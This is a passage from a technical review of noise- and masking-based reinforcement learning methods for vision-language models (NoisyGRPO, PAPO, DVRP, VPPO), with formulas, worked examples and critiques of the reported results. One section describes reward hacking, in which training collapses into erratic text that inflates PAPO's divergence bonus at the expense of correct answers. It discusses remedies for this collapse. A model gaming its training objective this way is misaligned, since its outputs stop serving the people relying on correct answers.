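GRPO's formula helps explain why such a small penalty did so much damage. Suppose all twelve answers are right. The six clean ones have a reward of 1 and the six noisy ones 0.9, so the mean is 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 for clean answers and −1 for noisy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation has turned a penalty of 0.1 into a full-sized signal against six right answers. If all twelve are wrong, the rewards are 0 and −0.1, and the six wrong clean answers get +1. The penalty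 has the most influence when the answers are all right or all wrong, because correctness then provides no signal to outweigh it.

### Treating the noise level as evidence

*NoisyGRPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the amount of noise in an image as evidence of the answer's quality, whereas NoisyRollout ignores it when scoring. This relies on the assumption that reasoning from a clearer image is more likely to rest on what the image shows. NoisyGRPO samples four answers per question, each with its own noise level *n*, drawn uniformly between 0 (the original image) and 1 (close to pure noise). The update pairs every answer with the original image, as in NoisyRollout.

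Each answer has a reward and a clarity score, 1 − *n*. The method standardises both within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, and then combines them:

$$\text{score}=(1-w)\times\text{reward}+w\times\text{clarity},\qquad w=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+v},\qquad v=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+S^2}$$

Here *S* is the standard deviation of the original rewards, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.01. Standardising the combined scores gives the advantages. In Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian terms, clarity is the prior estimate of an answer's quality and the reward is an imperfect observation of it, with α representing the uncertainty of the observation and *v* the uncertainty of the prior.

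The settings give clarity more weight when the rewards vary more. Suppose two of the four answers are right and all are in the required format. Then *S* is 0.5, *v* is 0.038 and *w* is 0.72, so clarity counts for more than twice as much as correctness:

| Noise level | Answer | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in NoisyGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Wrong | −1 | +0.99 |
| 0.3 | Right | +1 | +1.01 |
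| 0.6 | Wrong | −1 | −1.01 |
| 0.8 | Right | +1 | −0.99 |

Training encourages the wrong answer from the clearest image nearly as much as the right answer below it, and discourages the right answer from the noisiest image. The effect is often weaker in practice. About 10,000 of the 13,000 training questions are open-ended, and their reward measures how similar the answer's meaning is to the reference. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of only 0.1, *w* falls to 0.17.

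When all four answers are wrong, their standardised rewards are all zero, so only the clarity term remains, and the final standardisation scales it back up to full size. Qiu and colleagues present this as a strength, because plain GRPO learns nothing from such a group. But the resulting signal favours wrong answers that came from clearer images, which is useful only if the reasoning in those answers is better.

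Their data give the assumption some support. After standardising within each group, they found that clearer images went with more correct answers. In the raw data, this relationship broke down above a noise level of 0.3, which they attribute to differences in difficulty between questions. The Bayesian derivation also requires the gaps between reward and clarity to follow a normal distribution. Both of their statistical tests rejected this, though the researchers consider the fit close enough. The combined score still works as a weighted average, but there is less reason to regard its weights as optimal.

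They trained Qwen2.5-VL at two sizes, with these results:

| Test | 3B untrained | 3B GRPO | 3B NoisyGRPO | 7B untrained | 7B GRPO | 7B NoisyGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (general visual questions) | 55.4% | 54.5% | 58.2% | 63.2% | 62.6% | 65.8% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (real-world scenes) | 42.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 43.6% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| MME-CoT (quality of written reasoning) | not reported | 36.2 | 40.6 | not reported | 46.8 | 47.7 |
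| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 55.7% | 44.6% | 44.3% | 27.5% | 28.9% | 23.9% |
| AMBER, real objects mentioned | 69.9% | 68.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 63.2% |

NoisyGRPO beat GRPO on the first three tests at both model sizes. It also reduced the larger model's hallucinations by 5 points, but that model mentioned slightly fewer real objects.

The MMStar gains are probably overstated, because Qiu and colleagues had no validation set and chose their settings on MMStar itself. One setting is the similarity threshold below which an open-ended answer gets no reward. The smaller model scored 58.2% with their threshold of 0.6, but 56.5% with 0.5 and 56.4% with 0.7. About half of its 3.7-point lead over GRPO therefore depends on that choice.

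NoisyGRPO did worse than plain GRPO on MMStar when it added noise but scored answers in the ordinary way. NoisyRollout also uses ordinary scoring and did better than plain GRPO, but it starts with moderate noise and fades it out, while NoisyGRPO keeps drawing levels up to nearly pure noise throughout training. NoisyGRPO's scoring rule may be compensating for harm that gentler noise wouldn't cause. A direct comparison with NoisyRollout, which the NoisyGRPO paper doesn't include, would help settle this.

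NoisyGRPO also trained successfully while marking down noisy answers, although doing so made NoisyRollout diverge. The difference may be that NoisyGRPO keeps the KL penalty that holds the model near its starting point, while NoisyRollout drops it. Another possible reason is that NoisyGRPO's noise levels vary continuously, so the answers don't fall into two groups that the model can easily tell apart. Neither paper tests these explanations.

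The scoring rule is least suitable for questions about the overall content of an image, which can often be answered even under heavy noise. The noise level is then a poor indicator of an answer's quality but still affects its advantage. On MMStar's questions of this kind, both models scored slightly lower after training, with the smaller falling from 70.3% to 69.5% and the larger from 73.3% to 72.8%. Qiu and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method.

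## Loss terms that compare original and perturbed images

NoisyRollout changes which answers a model learns from. A second group of methods has the model write every answer from the original image, then runs the same text through the model with a perturbed image and measures how much the token probabilities change. With this measurement in the training objective, training can reward the model when its probabilities change after evidence is removed, which a program that only checks final answers can't do.

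### PAPO

In July 2025, Wang and colleagues published PAPO (Perception-Aware Policy Optimization), which later papers often use as a baseline. A training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes five answers to each question from the original image, and the trainer computes their advantages as in GRPO.
2. The code blacks out random patches of the image, each with a probability of 0.6.
3. The model processes each finished answer again with the masked image, without writing anything new. This gives every token a second probability.
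4. The trainer adds a bonus for the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

For each token, the quantity to maximise is

$$J_{\mathrm{token}}=L-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{mask}})-\eta_1 H(\pi_\theta)-\eta_2 H(\pi_{\mathrm{mask}})$$

The full objective averages this over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers and questions. *L* is GRPO's clipped term, applied to each token with separate lower and upper clipping limits. The β term keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself. The γ term is the new bonus, which rewards KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original image and with the masked one. The last two terms penalise the entropy of its predictions with each image.

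For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, β is 0.01, γ is 0.02 and both η weights are 0.05. The 3-billion-parameter model uses the same β and γ but no entropy penalties. The DAPO version drops the β term and uses a γ of 0.01 and η weights of 0.03.

Unlike plain GRPO, PAPO gives the model something to learn from even when all its answers are right, because it can still favour text that depends on the image. However, it doesn't measure whether the model interpreted the image correctly.

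The second pass makes training slower. A step took 428 seconds instead of 361 for the smaller model, an increase of 19%, and 367 instead of 259 for the larger, an increase of 42%. (The larger model ran on twice as many GPUs.)

### The bonus for one token

Suppose the model is about to write the length of the triangle's longer leg, and only 12 and 17 are possible. With the original image, it gives 12 a probability of 0.8. With the masked image, it gives 12 a probability of 0.2. The KL divergence is

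$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}=0.83.$$

Instead of summing over every possible token, PAPO uses an estimate that needs only the probability of the token the model actually wrote. The estimate, which the researcher John Schulman described in 2020, is *x* − ln *x* − 1, where *x* is a ratio of two probabilities. It averages to the right divergence only if the distribution that produced the token is in the denominator. The tokens came from the original image, so *x* should be the masked probability divided by the original one. The formula in Wang and colleagues' paper has the ratio the other way round, which gives a different result:

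| Token written | How often | Estimate with masked ÷ original | Estimate with original ÷ masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 17 | 20% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.83 | 1.42 |

The error matters more when masking changes a token's probability more. If masking cut the probability of the token "12" from 0.8 to 0.01, the estimate for that token would be 3.4 with the correct ratio and 74.6 with the printed one. A few tokens with such large estimates could dominate an update.

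The printed formula may be only a misprint, but the notes to the *PAPO* code (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) don't show which ratio the experiments used. Anyone reusing the code can test it on the example above, where an average of 0.83 is correct and 1.42 means the ratio is inverted.

The notes do explain how the bonus affects an update. By default, the code doesn't recompute the masked probabilities during the update, so it treats them as constants. With the correct ratio, the bonus then changes the log-probability of the written token with a strength of

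$$\gamma\left(1-\frac{\text{masked probability}}{\text{original probability}}\right).$$

In the example this is 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015 if the model wrote 12, and 0.02 × (−3) = −0.06 if it wrote 17. Training makes a token more likely if the image supports it and less likely if the image counts against it. These values are small compared with an advantage of around 1, but they apply to every token of every answer.

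The bonus does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If the model misread the label and gave 17 a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.2 without it, the bonus would reinforce 17 as strongly as a correct answer with the same probabilities.

### How training collapses

The reward for a correct answer is at most 1, but the divergence has no upper limit. Wang and colleagues found that training can increase the divergence at the expense of correct answers, which they call hacking.

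A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed when trained with γ at 0.02 and no entropy penalty. Its answers often began sensibly, then filled up with irrelevant words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the answers addressed the questions, and scored them about 18% lower than those of a model trained with GRPO. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. Erratic text probably makes large divergences easy to produce, because a small change in the input can alter which token comes next.

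During a collapse, the training reward fell and entropy rose with both the original and the masked image. The share of tokens reaching the upper clipping limit also grew, and the researchers recommend using this as an early warning. They also report a sharp fall in the divergence term, which is unexpected because training maximises it. Their graph labels the term a loss, so it may show the divergence with a minus sign.

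The weight γ has a large effect, as these results for the 3-billion-parameter model show:

| γ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 47.92% |
| 0.005 | 48.55% |
| 0.01 | 49.26% |
| 0.02 | 49.92% |
| 0.04 | 34.38% (collapsed) |

The best setting is only half of one that made the model collapse. Larger models and models trained with completely black images collapse more easily. Without the β term, a γ of 0.02 caused collapse even with entropy penalties, and Wang and colleagues recommend 0.01.

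The default settings in Hugging Face's *PAPO Trainer*, part of a popular open-source training library, are therefore surprising. The β term is off, and γ is 0.1, which is ten times the recommended weight unless the library scales the loss differently. The trainer also masks 30% of the image instead of 60%, which should make the divergence smaller but may not offset the larger weight.

### What the entropy penalties do

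Rising entropy accompanied the collapse, so Wang and colleagues tried penalising it. They compared four remedies on the 7-billion-parameter model with γ at 0.02:

| Remedy | Did training collapse? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger β | No | 60.42% |
| Entropy penalty with the original image | No | 61.12% |
| Entropy penalty with the masked image | Yes, but later | not reported |
| Both entropy penalties | No | 61.66% |

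The penalty has to be strong enough to prevent collapse. With both weights at 0.01, training collapsed late in the run, while 0.03 and 0.05 prevented this. The collapsed run still averaged 59.35%, above plain GRPO's 58.78%, because its score on the counting test rose from 73.9% to 92.5%. Without that test, it averaged 55.2% against GRPO's 56.9%. Since a model can collapse without lowering its average score, reading some of its answers is also useful.

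The paper's entropy formula also seems to have the wrong sign. It defines entropy as the log-probability of the answer, but entropy is the average of the *negative* log-probability. For the 0.8/0.2 token, the entropy is 0.50 and the average log-probability is −0.50. The printed objective subtracts the log-probability, which would encourage high entropy, but Wang and colleagues state that they want low entropy with both images.

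Hugging Face instead describes the aim as low entropy with the original image and high entropy with the masked one. This contradicts the paper, but there is a good argument for it, since a model that can't see a label should be unsure what the label is.

To see how the penalty treats uncertainty, suppose the model still gives 12 a probability of 0.8 with the original image. The last column combines the two terms that depend on the masked image, using the weights for the 7-billion-parameter model:

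| Probability of 12 with the masked image | KL divergence | Entropy with the masked image | 0.02 × divergence − 0.05 × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.025 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 | −0.031 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.50 | −0.008 |
| 0.01 | 3.19 | 0.06 | +0.061 |

The model scores lowest when it is completely unsure, which is the sensible response to a hidden label. It scores highest when it becomes almost certain of 17, although nothing in the masked image supports that answer. The two terms therefore reward a confident change of answer more than uncertainty.

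The second penalty may have had no effect. When the code treats the masked probabilities as constants, the penalty on their entropy can't change the model. The *PAPO* notes acknowledge that the penalty can directly affect the update only with another pass through the model, and report that adding this pass made no significant difference. If the published runs used this default, training with one penalty is the same as training with two, and the 0.54-point gap between them in the table of remedies is chance variation between runs. In that case, other gaps of half a point deserve little weight.

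### How much PAPO gained

Wang and colleagues averaged nine scores from eight benchmarks, counting MathVerse's most diagram-dependent questions twice. They sampled eight answers to each question, which reduces random variation in testing but not variation between training runs.

| Model and training | Without PAPO's terms | With them | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.92% | 49.92% | 2.00 |
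| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.78% | 61.66% | 2.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.84% | 49.30% | 2.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO without the β term | 50.18% | 53.15% | 2.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO without the β term | 61.30% | 61.47% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.40% | 55.24% | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.01% (collapsed) | 63.16% | 8.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.27% | 63.16% | 0.89 |

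PAPO improves the 3-billion-parameter model by 2 to 3 points with each algorithm. Its gains for the 7-billion-parameter model depend heavily on the baseline. Removing the β term from GRPO raised that model's score by 2.52 points, nearly as much as PAPO did. The largest gain, which the paper's abstract gives as a relative improvement of 17.5%, is over a collapsed model, and an entropy penalty alone recovered most of that difference.

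The 7-billion-parameter model's gain over plain GRPO also comes largely from the counting test, which accounts for 61% of it. The counting score rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, while the other eight scores rose by an average of 1.3 points. Plain DAPO reached 90.1% on counting even in the collapsed run, so a high score on this test doesn't require a reward for using the image.

Counting also accounts for much of the evidence that PAPO helps most on questions that depend on the image. On the four scores for such questions, the smaller model gained 2.6 points on average, compared with 1.5 on the general benchmarks. Without counting, its average gain on image-dependent questions falls to 1.2 points. The larger model's falls from 5.3 to 1.7 points, which is still above its gain of 1.0 on the general benchmarks.

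Neither PAPO nor NoisyRollout consistently scores higher in direct comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' tests of the 3-billion-parameter model, combining the two methods gave the highest average, 51.9%, compared with 50.6% for GRPO with NoisyRollout, 49.9% for PAPO and 47.9% for GRPO alone, although these results come from single runs. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on six general and four medical benchmarks. NoisyRollout scored higher with the 3-billion-parameter model, 61.4% to 60.4%, but PAPO scored higher with the 7-billion-parameter one, 67.2% to 65.1%.

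Wang and colleagues also report a 30.5% reduction in perception errors, but don't make clear what it is a percentage of. Their original sample had 200 mistakes, 134 of them in perception. A drop of 61 cases would be exactly 30.5% of 200, but no whole number is 30.5% of 134, so the figure may mean that the share of perception errors fell by 30.5 percentage points.

Their follow-up of 60 perception errors has a different weakness. It started with questions the GRPO model had answered wrongly, and the models' answers are partly random, so some would probably have come out right on a second attempt without any further training. Sampling new answers from the GRPO model would show how many, and counting the questions that only PAPO got wrong would show how often it did worse.

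### DVRP adds a penalty for reacting to noise

PAPO trains for sensitivity to missing evidence. Gao and colleagues published DVRP (Differential Visual Reasoning Policy) in January 2026, which also trains for robustness to noise. The model writes its answers from the original image, then processes each one again with a masked image and with a copy containing diffusion noise. The objective is

$$J_{\mathrm{DVRP}}=J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+0.01\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\mathrm{orig}}\|\pi^{\mathrm{mask}})-0.01\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\mathrm{orig}}\|\pi^{\mathrm{noise}})-0.05\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\pi^{\mathrm{noise}})+H(\pi^{\mathrm{mask}})\bigr].$$

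The two divergence terms have equal weights, so the model gets a net bonus when masking causes a larger divergence than noise does. In the triangle example from the start, the divergence was 0.37 with the leg blacked out and 0.002 with light grain, so the net bonus is 0.01 × (0.37 − 0.002), or about 0.0037. A model gets no bonus if it ignores the picture, since both divergences are then zero, or if it reacts equally to every kind of damage.

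Gao and colleagues describe computing the divergence using the full distribution over tokens, which avoids PAPO's problem with the ratio. They penalise entropy with the noisy and masked images but not with the original. In Wang and colleagues' tests, penalising entropy with the masked image alone didn't prevent collapse. DVRP may be safer because its noise penalty keeps the predictions from the noisy image close to those from the original, so low entropy with one should usually mean low entropy with the other.

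The entropy penalty on the masked image has the same drawback as in PAPO. If the code averages both terms over tokens in the same way, the drawback is larger in DVRP because its divergence bonus has half the weight.

DVRP needs two extra passes per answer, one more than PAPO. Gao and colleagues report 1,000 to 2,000 seconds per training step on four A800 GPUs but give no time for plain GRPO on the same machines, so we don't know how much time DVRP adds. Wang and colleagues' step times can't be used to estimate it because they come from faster GPUs.

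To measure what each part contributes, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with masking alone, with noise alone and with both, using different training data for mathematics and medicine:

| Training | Six general benchmarks | Four medical benchmarks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0% | 70.4% | 65.4% |
| With masking | 64.0% | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| With noise | 63.0% | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| With both | 65.2% | 76.4% | 69.7% |

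Masking added 2.7 points overall, noise added 1.6, and using both added 4.3, the sum of the separate gains. If the results are reliable, the two loss terms improve the model in different ways. Masking alone helped more than noise alone in both subjects, though noise did better on one medical benchmark, VQA-RAD, with 80.2% against 78.2%.

Another table in the same paper casts doubt on the mathematical results. It gives 65.2% for masking at the chosen ratio, noise at the chosen step, and the full method, with identical scores on all six benchmarks. The masking and noise rows may show the full method with one setting varied at a time, but the medical rows in that table match the scores of the versions that use only masking or only noise. If masking alone did score 65.2% in mathematics, adding noise did not improve the score there.

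The DVRP paper may also have taken its baseline scores from Wang and colleagues' earlier paper. Like the DAPO scores discussed earlier, its six general scores for PAPO-7B match the published ones to within 0.1 points, and four of its six GRPO scores also match. If it did reuse these scores, the baselines had two passes through the training data while DVRP had three. The GRPO baseline would also have kept the β term, which DVRP drops. Dropping that term alone raised the general benchmark score of Wang and colleagues' GRPO-7B by 1.5 points, about half of DVRP's 3.2-point lead.

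The medical results don't have this problem, since the earlier paper contains no medical scores. DVRP also made its largest gains there, scoring 6.0 points above GRPO and 4.0 above PAPO. Gao and colleagues chose weaker masking and noise for medicine but don't state whether they adjusted PAPO's masking in the same way, so part of the lead over PAPO could come from that choice.

The DVRP paper used Gemini-3-Pro to compare the reasoning of different models on 50 questions, and reports that DVRP's reasoning was more faithful to the images. It gives examples from this comparison but no scores. More importantly, it reports blank-image results only for the GRPO and DAPO models. DVRP was designed to prevent blind reasoning, so its score on blank images is the result most needed to judge whether it worked.

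### VPPO uses the difference as a weight

*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VPPO (Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization), which uses the divergence to decide where to learn without rewarding the divergence itself.

For each token, VPPO calculates the divergence between the model's predictions when it sees the original image and when it sees a masked version. Huang and colleagues measured these divergences for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVerse questions that depend on diagrams. Most tokens depended very little on the image, and those that did depend on it were mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives. The average divergence over a whole answer was typically around 0.09, but a smaller group of answers had averages well above that.

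Suppose the model writes "The longer leg is 12, so the hypotenuse is 13." Masking the label in the image strongly affects the prediction of "12", but hardly affects "The" or "is". It may hardly affect "13" either, because the model has already written "12" and can calculate the hypotenuse. The divergence therefore tends to be largest where the model first writes down a fact from the image.

VPPO uses the measurements twice. It updates the model only on the 40% of tokens in each answer with the largest divergences. It also multiplies each answer's advantage by

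$$\alpha_i=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,\frac{\bar S_i-\min_j\bar S_j}{\max_j\bar S_j-\min_j\bar S_j}$$

where *S̄ᵢ* is the answer's average divergence and the minimum and maximum are over the training batch. β_min is 0.9, and β_max changes during training.

Consider the four triangle answers from the start, with β_max at 1.1. Suppose the model read the labels in one right answer and one wrong one, and only guessed in the other two:

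| Answer | Average divergence | GRPO advantage | VPPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, from reading the labels | 0.15 | +1 | +1.1 |
| 13, from memory | 0.03 | +1 | +0.9 |
| 17, from misreading a label | 0.15 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 7, from a guess | 0.03 | −1 | −0.9 |

The table assumes that 0.03 and 0.15 are the lowest and highest values in the batch. VPPO reinforces the right reading more than the right guess, and discourages the misreading more than the wrong guess. PAPO's bonus would favour the image-dependent tokens in both the right and the wrong answer. With VPPO, correctness still determines whether an answer is reinforced or discouraged, and the adjustment's limited range prevents a model from gaining an unlimited advantage from erratic text. The drawback is that a lucky guess still gets +0.9.

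Huang and colleagues report average improvements over the baseline of 19.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 32-billion-parameter one, but they don't specify in their introduction whether the baseline is the untrained model or one trained with DAPO. Without knowing which, we can't compare these figures with PAPO's, because most of an improvement over an untrained model could come from reinforcement learning alone. They added a small entropy penalty to both VPPO and the baseline, which makes their comparison with DAPO fairer than one with a collapsed run.

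They also argue mathematically that VPPO makes training less noisy. Updating only 40% of the tokens reduces the variance of the update to about 40% of its usual value, if the tokens contribute independently and α stays near 1. Choosing 40% of the tokens at random would reduce the variance by the same amount, but would lose 60% of the useful signal. The standard deviation of the noise falls to √0.4, or about 63%, of its usual value, so selecting tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio only if the chosen tokens carry more than 63% of the signal. Only an experiment can show whether image-dependent tokens do so, and a run with randomly chosen tokens would be the natural control.

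Song and colleagues, whose comparison of noise and masking appears earlier, use a measure that depends on which token the model wrote:

$$c_t=1-\frac{\text{masked probability}}{\text{original probability}}$$

In the earlier example, Song and colleagues' measure is 0.75 if the model wrote 12 and −3 if it wrote 17, whereas VPPO would give both tokens a divergence of 0.83. Their measure therefore distinguishes a token that the image supports from one that it counts against. It also determines the direction of PAPO's bonus when the masked probabilities are constant.

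Song and colleagues' method increases a token's advantage when the image supports that token, but never by enough to change the advantage's sign. In a wrong answer, this weakens the penalty on image-supported tokens, whereas VPPO concentrates the penalty on them. Weakening the penalty makes sense when the model read a diagram correctly but made an arithmetic mistake, and concentrating it makes more sense when the model misread the diagram.

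Their method also gives some credit to tokens that come shortly before image-dependent ones, especially where the model was uncertain what to write next. A decision such as "First find the longer leg" may not depend on the image itself, so VPPO could leave it out of the update, even though it leads the model to look up the label.

### Does a larger difference mean better seeing?

A large divergence shows that the model's output depends on the image, but not that the model interprets the image correctly. A model that reliably misreads 12 as 17 can have the same divergence as one that reads the number correctly. The correctness reward should discourage such misreadings over many examples.

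A larger divergence can even reflect weaker reasoning. In the earlier sales chart, black squares hid the East bar, but a model could still calculate its value of 70 by subtracting the other bars from the printed total. Suppose two models both give 70 a probability of 0.8 with the full chart. With the masked chart, the one that can do the subtraction stays at 0.8, while the one that can't falls to 0.4. Only the second model gets a bonus for divergence, although the first made better use of what was visible.

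Random masks can miss the evidence for an answer or leave enough of it visible to support the answer. PAPO and DVRP still reward the model for diverging from its output on the original image, so they can train it to abandon an answer that the masked image still supports.

The benchmark results are some evidence of better perception. On OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, the smaller model scored 27.2% with PAPO and 26.3% with GRPO, while the larger one scored 32.1% with PAPO and 31.2% with GRPO. The gains are small, but this test is closer to pure perception than a geometry problem.

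Wang and colleagues also checked whether PAPO makes models depend on images that have nothing to do with the question. They attached images of pure noise to questions from MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam. The smaller model scored 40.7% with PAPO and 39.3% with GRPO, and the larger scored 50.6% with PAPO and 50.8% with GRPO. PAPO therefore didn't make the models noticeably worse at ignoring a useless image, though a misleading one would be a harder test.

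Masking the evidence for the answer, instead of random patches, would make the divergence easier to interpret. Zhu and colleagues, who built VisualFLIP, propose local masking of this kind. If the question is the length of a triangle's longer leg, the mask covers the label 12 and leaves the rest of the triangle visible. A change in the answer then has an obvious cause, and the model can't earn the bonus by reacting to the loss of most of the picture. The evidence is harder to locate in photographs than in diagrams drawn by a program, where the position of each label is already known. In a photograph, a person or another model has to find it, and a mistake would reward the wrong response.

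Even then, the model might react to the black square itself, so the test needs a control that covers a random region of the same size. Suppose covering the 12 produces a divergence of 0.83. If the control produces 0.05, most of the reaction comes from losing the label. If it produces 0.75, the model is reacting mainly to damage of any kind. Repeating the control with several random regions helps, because one of them may cover another useful part of the diagram.

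Comparing these two divergences before and after training would show how the bonus changed the model. If both rise, the model has become more sensitive to black squares in general. If only the first rises, the model has come to depend more on the relevant evidence, but this counts as better seeing only if its accuracy on original images also improves. Pairs of edited images, such as those in VisualFLIP, test this dependence and accuracy together.

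## Setting the strength and the schedule

PAPO needs a masking ratio, NoisyRollout needs a starting noise step and a rule for lowering it, and DVRP needs all three. Settings that are too weak add little, and ones that are too strong can ruin a training run. The published tests cover only a few values, mostly with one run each, so they show which settings to avoid more reliably than which is best.

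### How much of the image to mask

With random masking, the ratio determines how often the mask hides the evidence. These are the chances for evidence that covers one patch or four:

| Masking ratio | One patch: hidden | Four patches: all hidden | Four patches: partly hidden | Four patches: all visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.2% | 59% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 3% | 84% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 13% | 84% | 3% |
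| 0.8 | 80% | 41% | 59% | 0.2% |

A low ratio often leaves the evidence readable, while a very high one removes so much that the result is close to a blank image. The best ratio should therefore lie somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues tested four ratios on the 3-billion-parameter model, apparently with PAPO's bonus at a weight of 0.01:

| Masking ratio | General benchmarks | Image-dependent benchmarks | All |
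|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 51.89% | 42.97% | 47.92% |
| 0.4 | 52.51% | 44.12% | 48.78% |
| 0.6 | 52.53% | 45.17% | 49.26% |
| 0.8 | 52.57% | 44.24% | 48.87% |
| 1.0 (black image) | 52.13% | 43.98% | 48.51% |

The ratio of 0.6 scored highest, but by only 0.39 points over 0.8 and 0.48 over 0.4. Gaps this small could be chance. On the general benchmarks, the three partial ratios score within 0.06 points of each other, so the lead of the 0.6 ratio comes entirely from the four image-dependent scores. One of those is the counting score, which has varied by many points between training methods. A difference of about four points on the counting test alone would explain the lead over 0.4.

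The project page for *PAPO* recommends a ratio of 0.6 to 0.8, although 0.4 did almost as well as 0.8. The evidence against a completely black image is stronger, because that setting scored lowest of the four and made training collapse sooner. Hugging Face's default of 0.3 is lower than any ratio tested.

Hiding more of the image usually changes the model's probabilities more, so a higher ratio produces a larger bonus at the same weight. Comparing ratios at a fixed weight therefore also varies the size of the bonus, and a model trained at a ratio of 0.8 might do better with a smaller weight.

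### Medical images and mathematics

Gao and colleagues varied both the masking ratio and the starting noise step for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found opposite trends in mathematics and medicine:

| Setting | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 62.0% | 70.4% |
| Masking ratio 0.2 | 63.3% | 74.3% |
| Masking ratio 0.4 | 64.3% | 73.1% |
| Masking ratio 0.6 | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Noise from step 100 | 63.6% | 73.0% |
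| Noise from step 300 | 64.6% | 71.8% |
| Noise from step 500 | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| Full DVRP, best settings for each subject | 65.2% | 76.4% |

Their explanation is that a diagnosis often depends on a fine detail, such as a small lesion or its boundary, which heavy masking or noise can easily destroy. They add that strong noise may resemble medical scanner artefacts. They argue that diagrams and everyday photographs contain more redundant information, and that strong perturbation therefore makes the model learn the overall structure.

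This explanation makes sense for noise, because DVRP trains the model to keep its output even when the noise has hidden the lesion. Starting from step 500 left the medical average slightly below plain GRPO's, with lower scores on Slake and PathVQA and higher scores on the other two tests.

The same explanation is less convincing for DVRP, where masking has the opposite purpose. A masking ratio of 0.6 scored 2.9 points lower than a ratio of 0.2, with lower scores on all four tests. Yet the higher ratio hides a one-patch lesion three times as often, and hiding the lesion should produce a better training example.

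Heavy masking may instead make the bonus too easy to earn. When 60% of a chest X-ray is black, almost every statement about it becomes less certain, including which organ it shows. The model can then increase the divergence without attending to the lesion. With 20% masked, the organ remains obvious and only details become uncertain. The larger divergence at 60% could also have made the bonus too strong for this data. Lowering the bonus's weight at 60% would test this, but Gao and colleagues used the same weight throughout.

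The redundancy argument also has a weakness, since the length label on a triangle can be as small as a lesion. The difference may lie in the question. A geometry problem often repeats some of the diagram's numbers in its text, so a model can still find the answer when the image is heavily damaged. A question like "Is there a fracture?" repeats none of the information in the image.

The three rows at 65.2% in the mathematics column have identical scores on every benchmark. They probably all describe the full method, so the column can't show what masking or noise does by itself.

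Every preferred setting is at the edge of the range that Gao and colleagues tested. They chose the highest ratio and step for mathematics and the lowest of each for medicine, so the best values could lie outside that range. The results do support a warning against copying a setting from diagrams to medical images, since doing so lowered scores by about 3 points with either perturbation.

### The starting noise in NoisyRollout

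Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K from seven starting steps. The noise faded during training in every run:

| Starting noise step | 0 (plain GRPO) | 100 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 550 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K (in-domain) | 51.4% | 52.7% | 53.4% | 54.6% | 54.9% | 39.6% | diverged |
| Five out-of-domain benchmarks | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 59.2% | 57.7% | diverged |

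Accuracy rises gradually up to 500, then the in-domain score falls by 15 points. At 550, the model scores 39.4%, the same as before training.

The difference between 400 and 500 is much less certain than the fall. Across the four orderings of the training data mentioned earlier, in-domain scores from step 500 ranged from 53.7% to 54.9%. Their mean of 54.2% is lower than the score of the single run from step 400. The out-of-domain averages ranged from 58.4% to 59.2%, with a mean of 58.8%. The table shows the best of these four runs, so it exaggerates the advantage of 500. Step 400 may give most of the benefit with more room for error.

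The run from step 550 has an out-of-domain average half a point above plain GRPO, even though the model's in-domain training gains have disappeared. Liu and colleagues don't explain this puzzling result. Someone who checked only the out-of-domain average would have mistaken a failed run for a modest success.

On 2,100 questions from MMK12, a starting step of 450 gave the best out-of-domain average, 59.4%, compared with 58.5% for step 300, 58.3% for 400, 58.7% for 500 and 57.9% for plain GRPO. The dip at 400 suggests that chance accounts for some of the differences, and only one run supports 450 specifically. All four noisy runs beat plain GRPO, and none failed, including the one from step 500.

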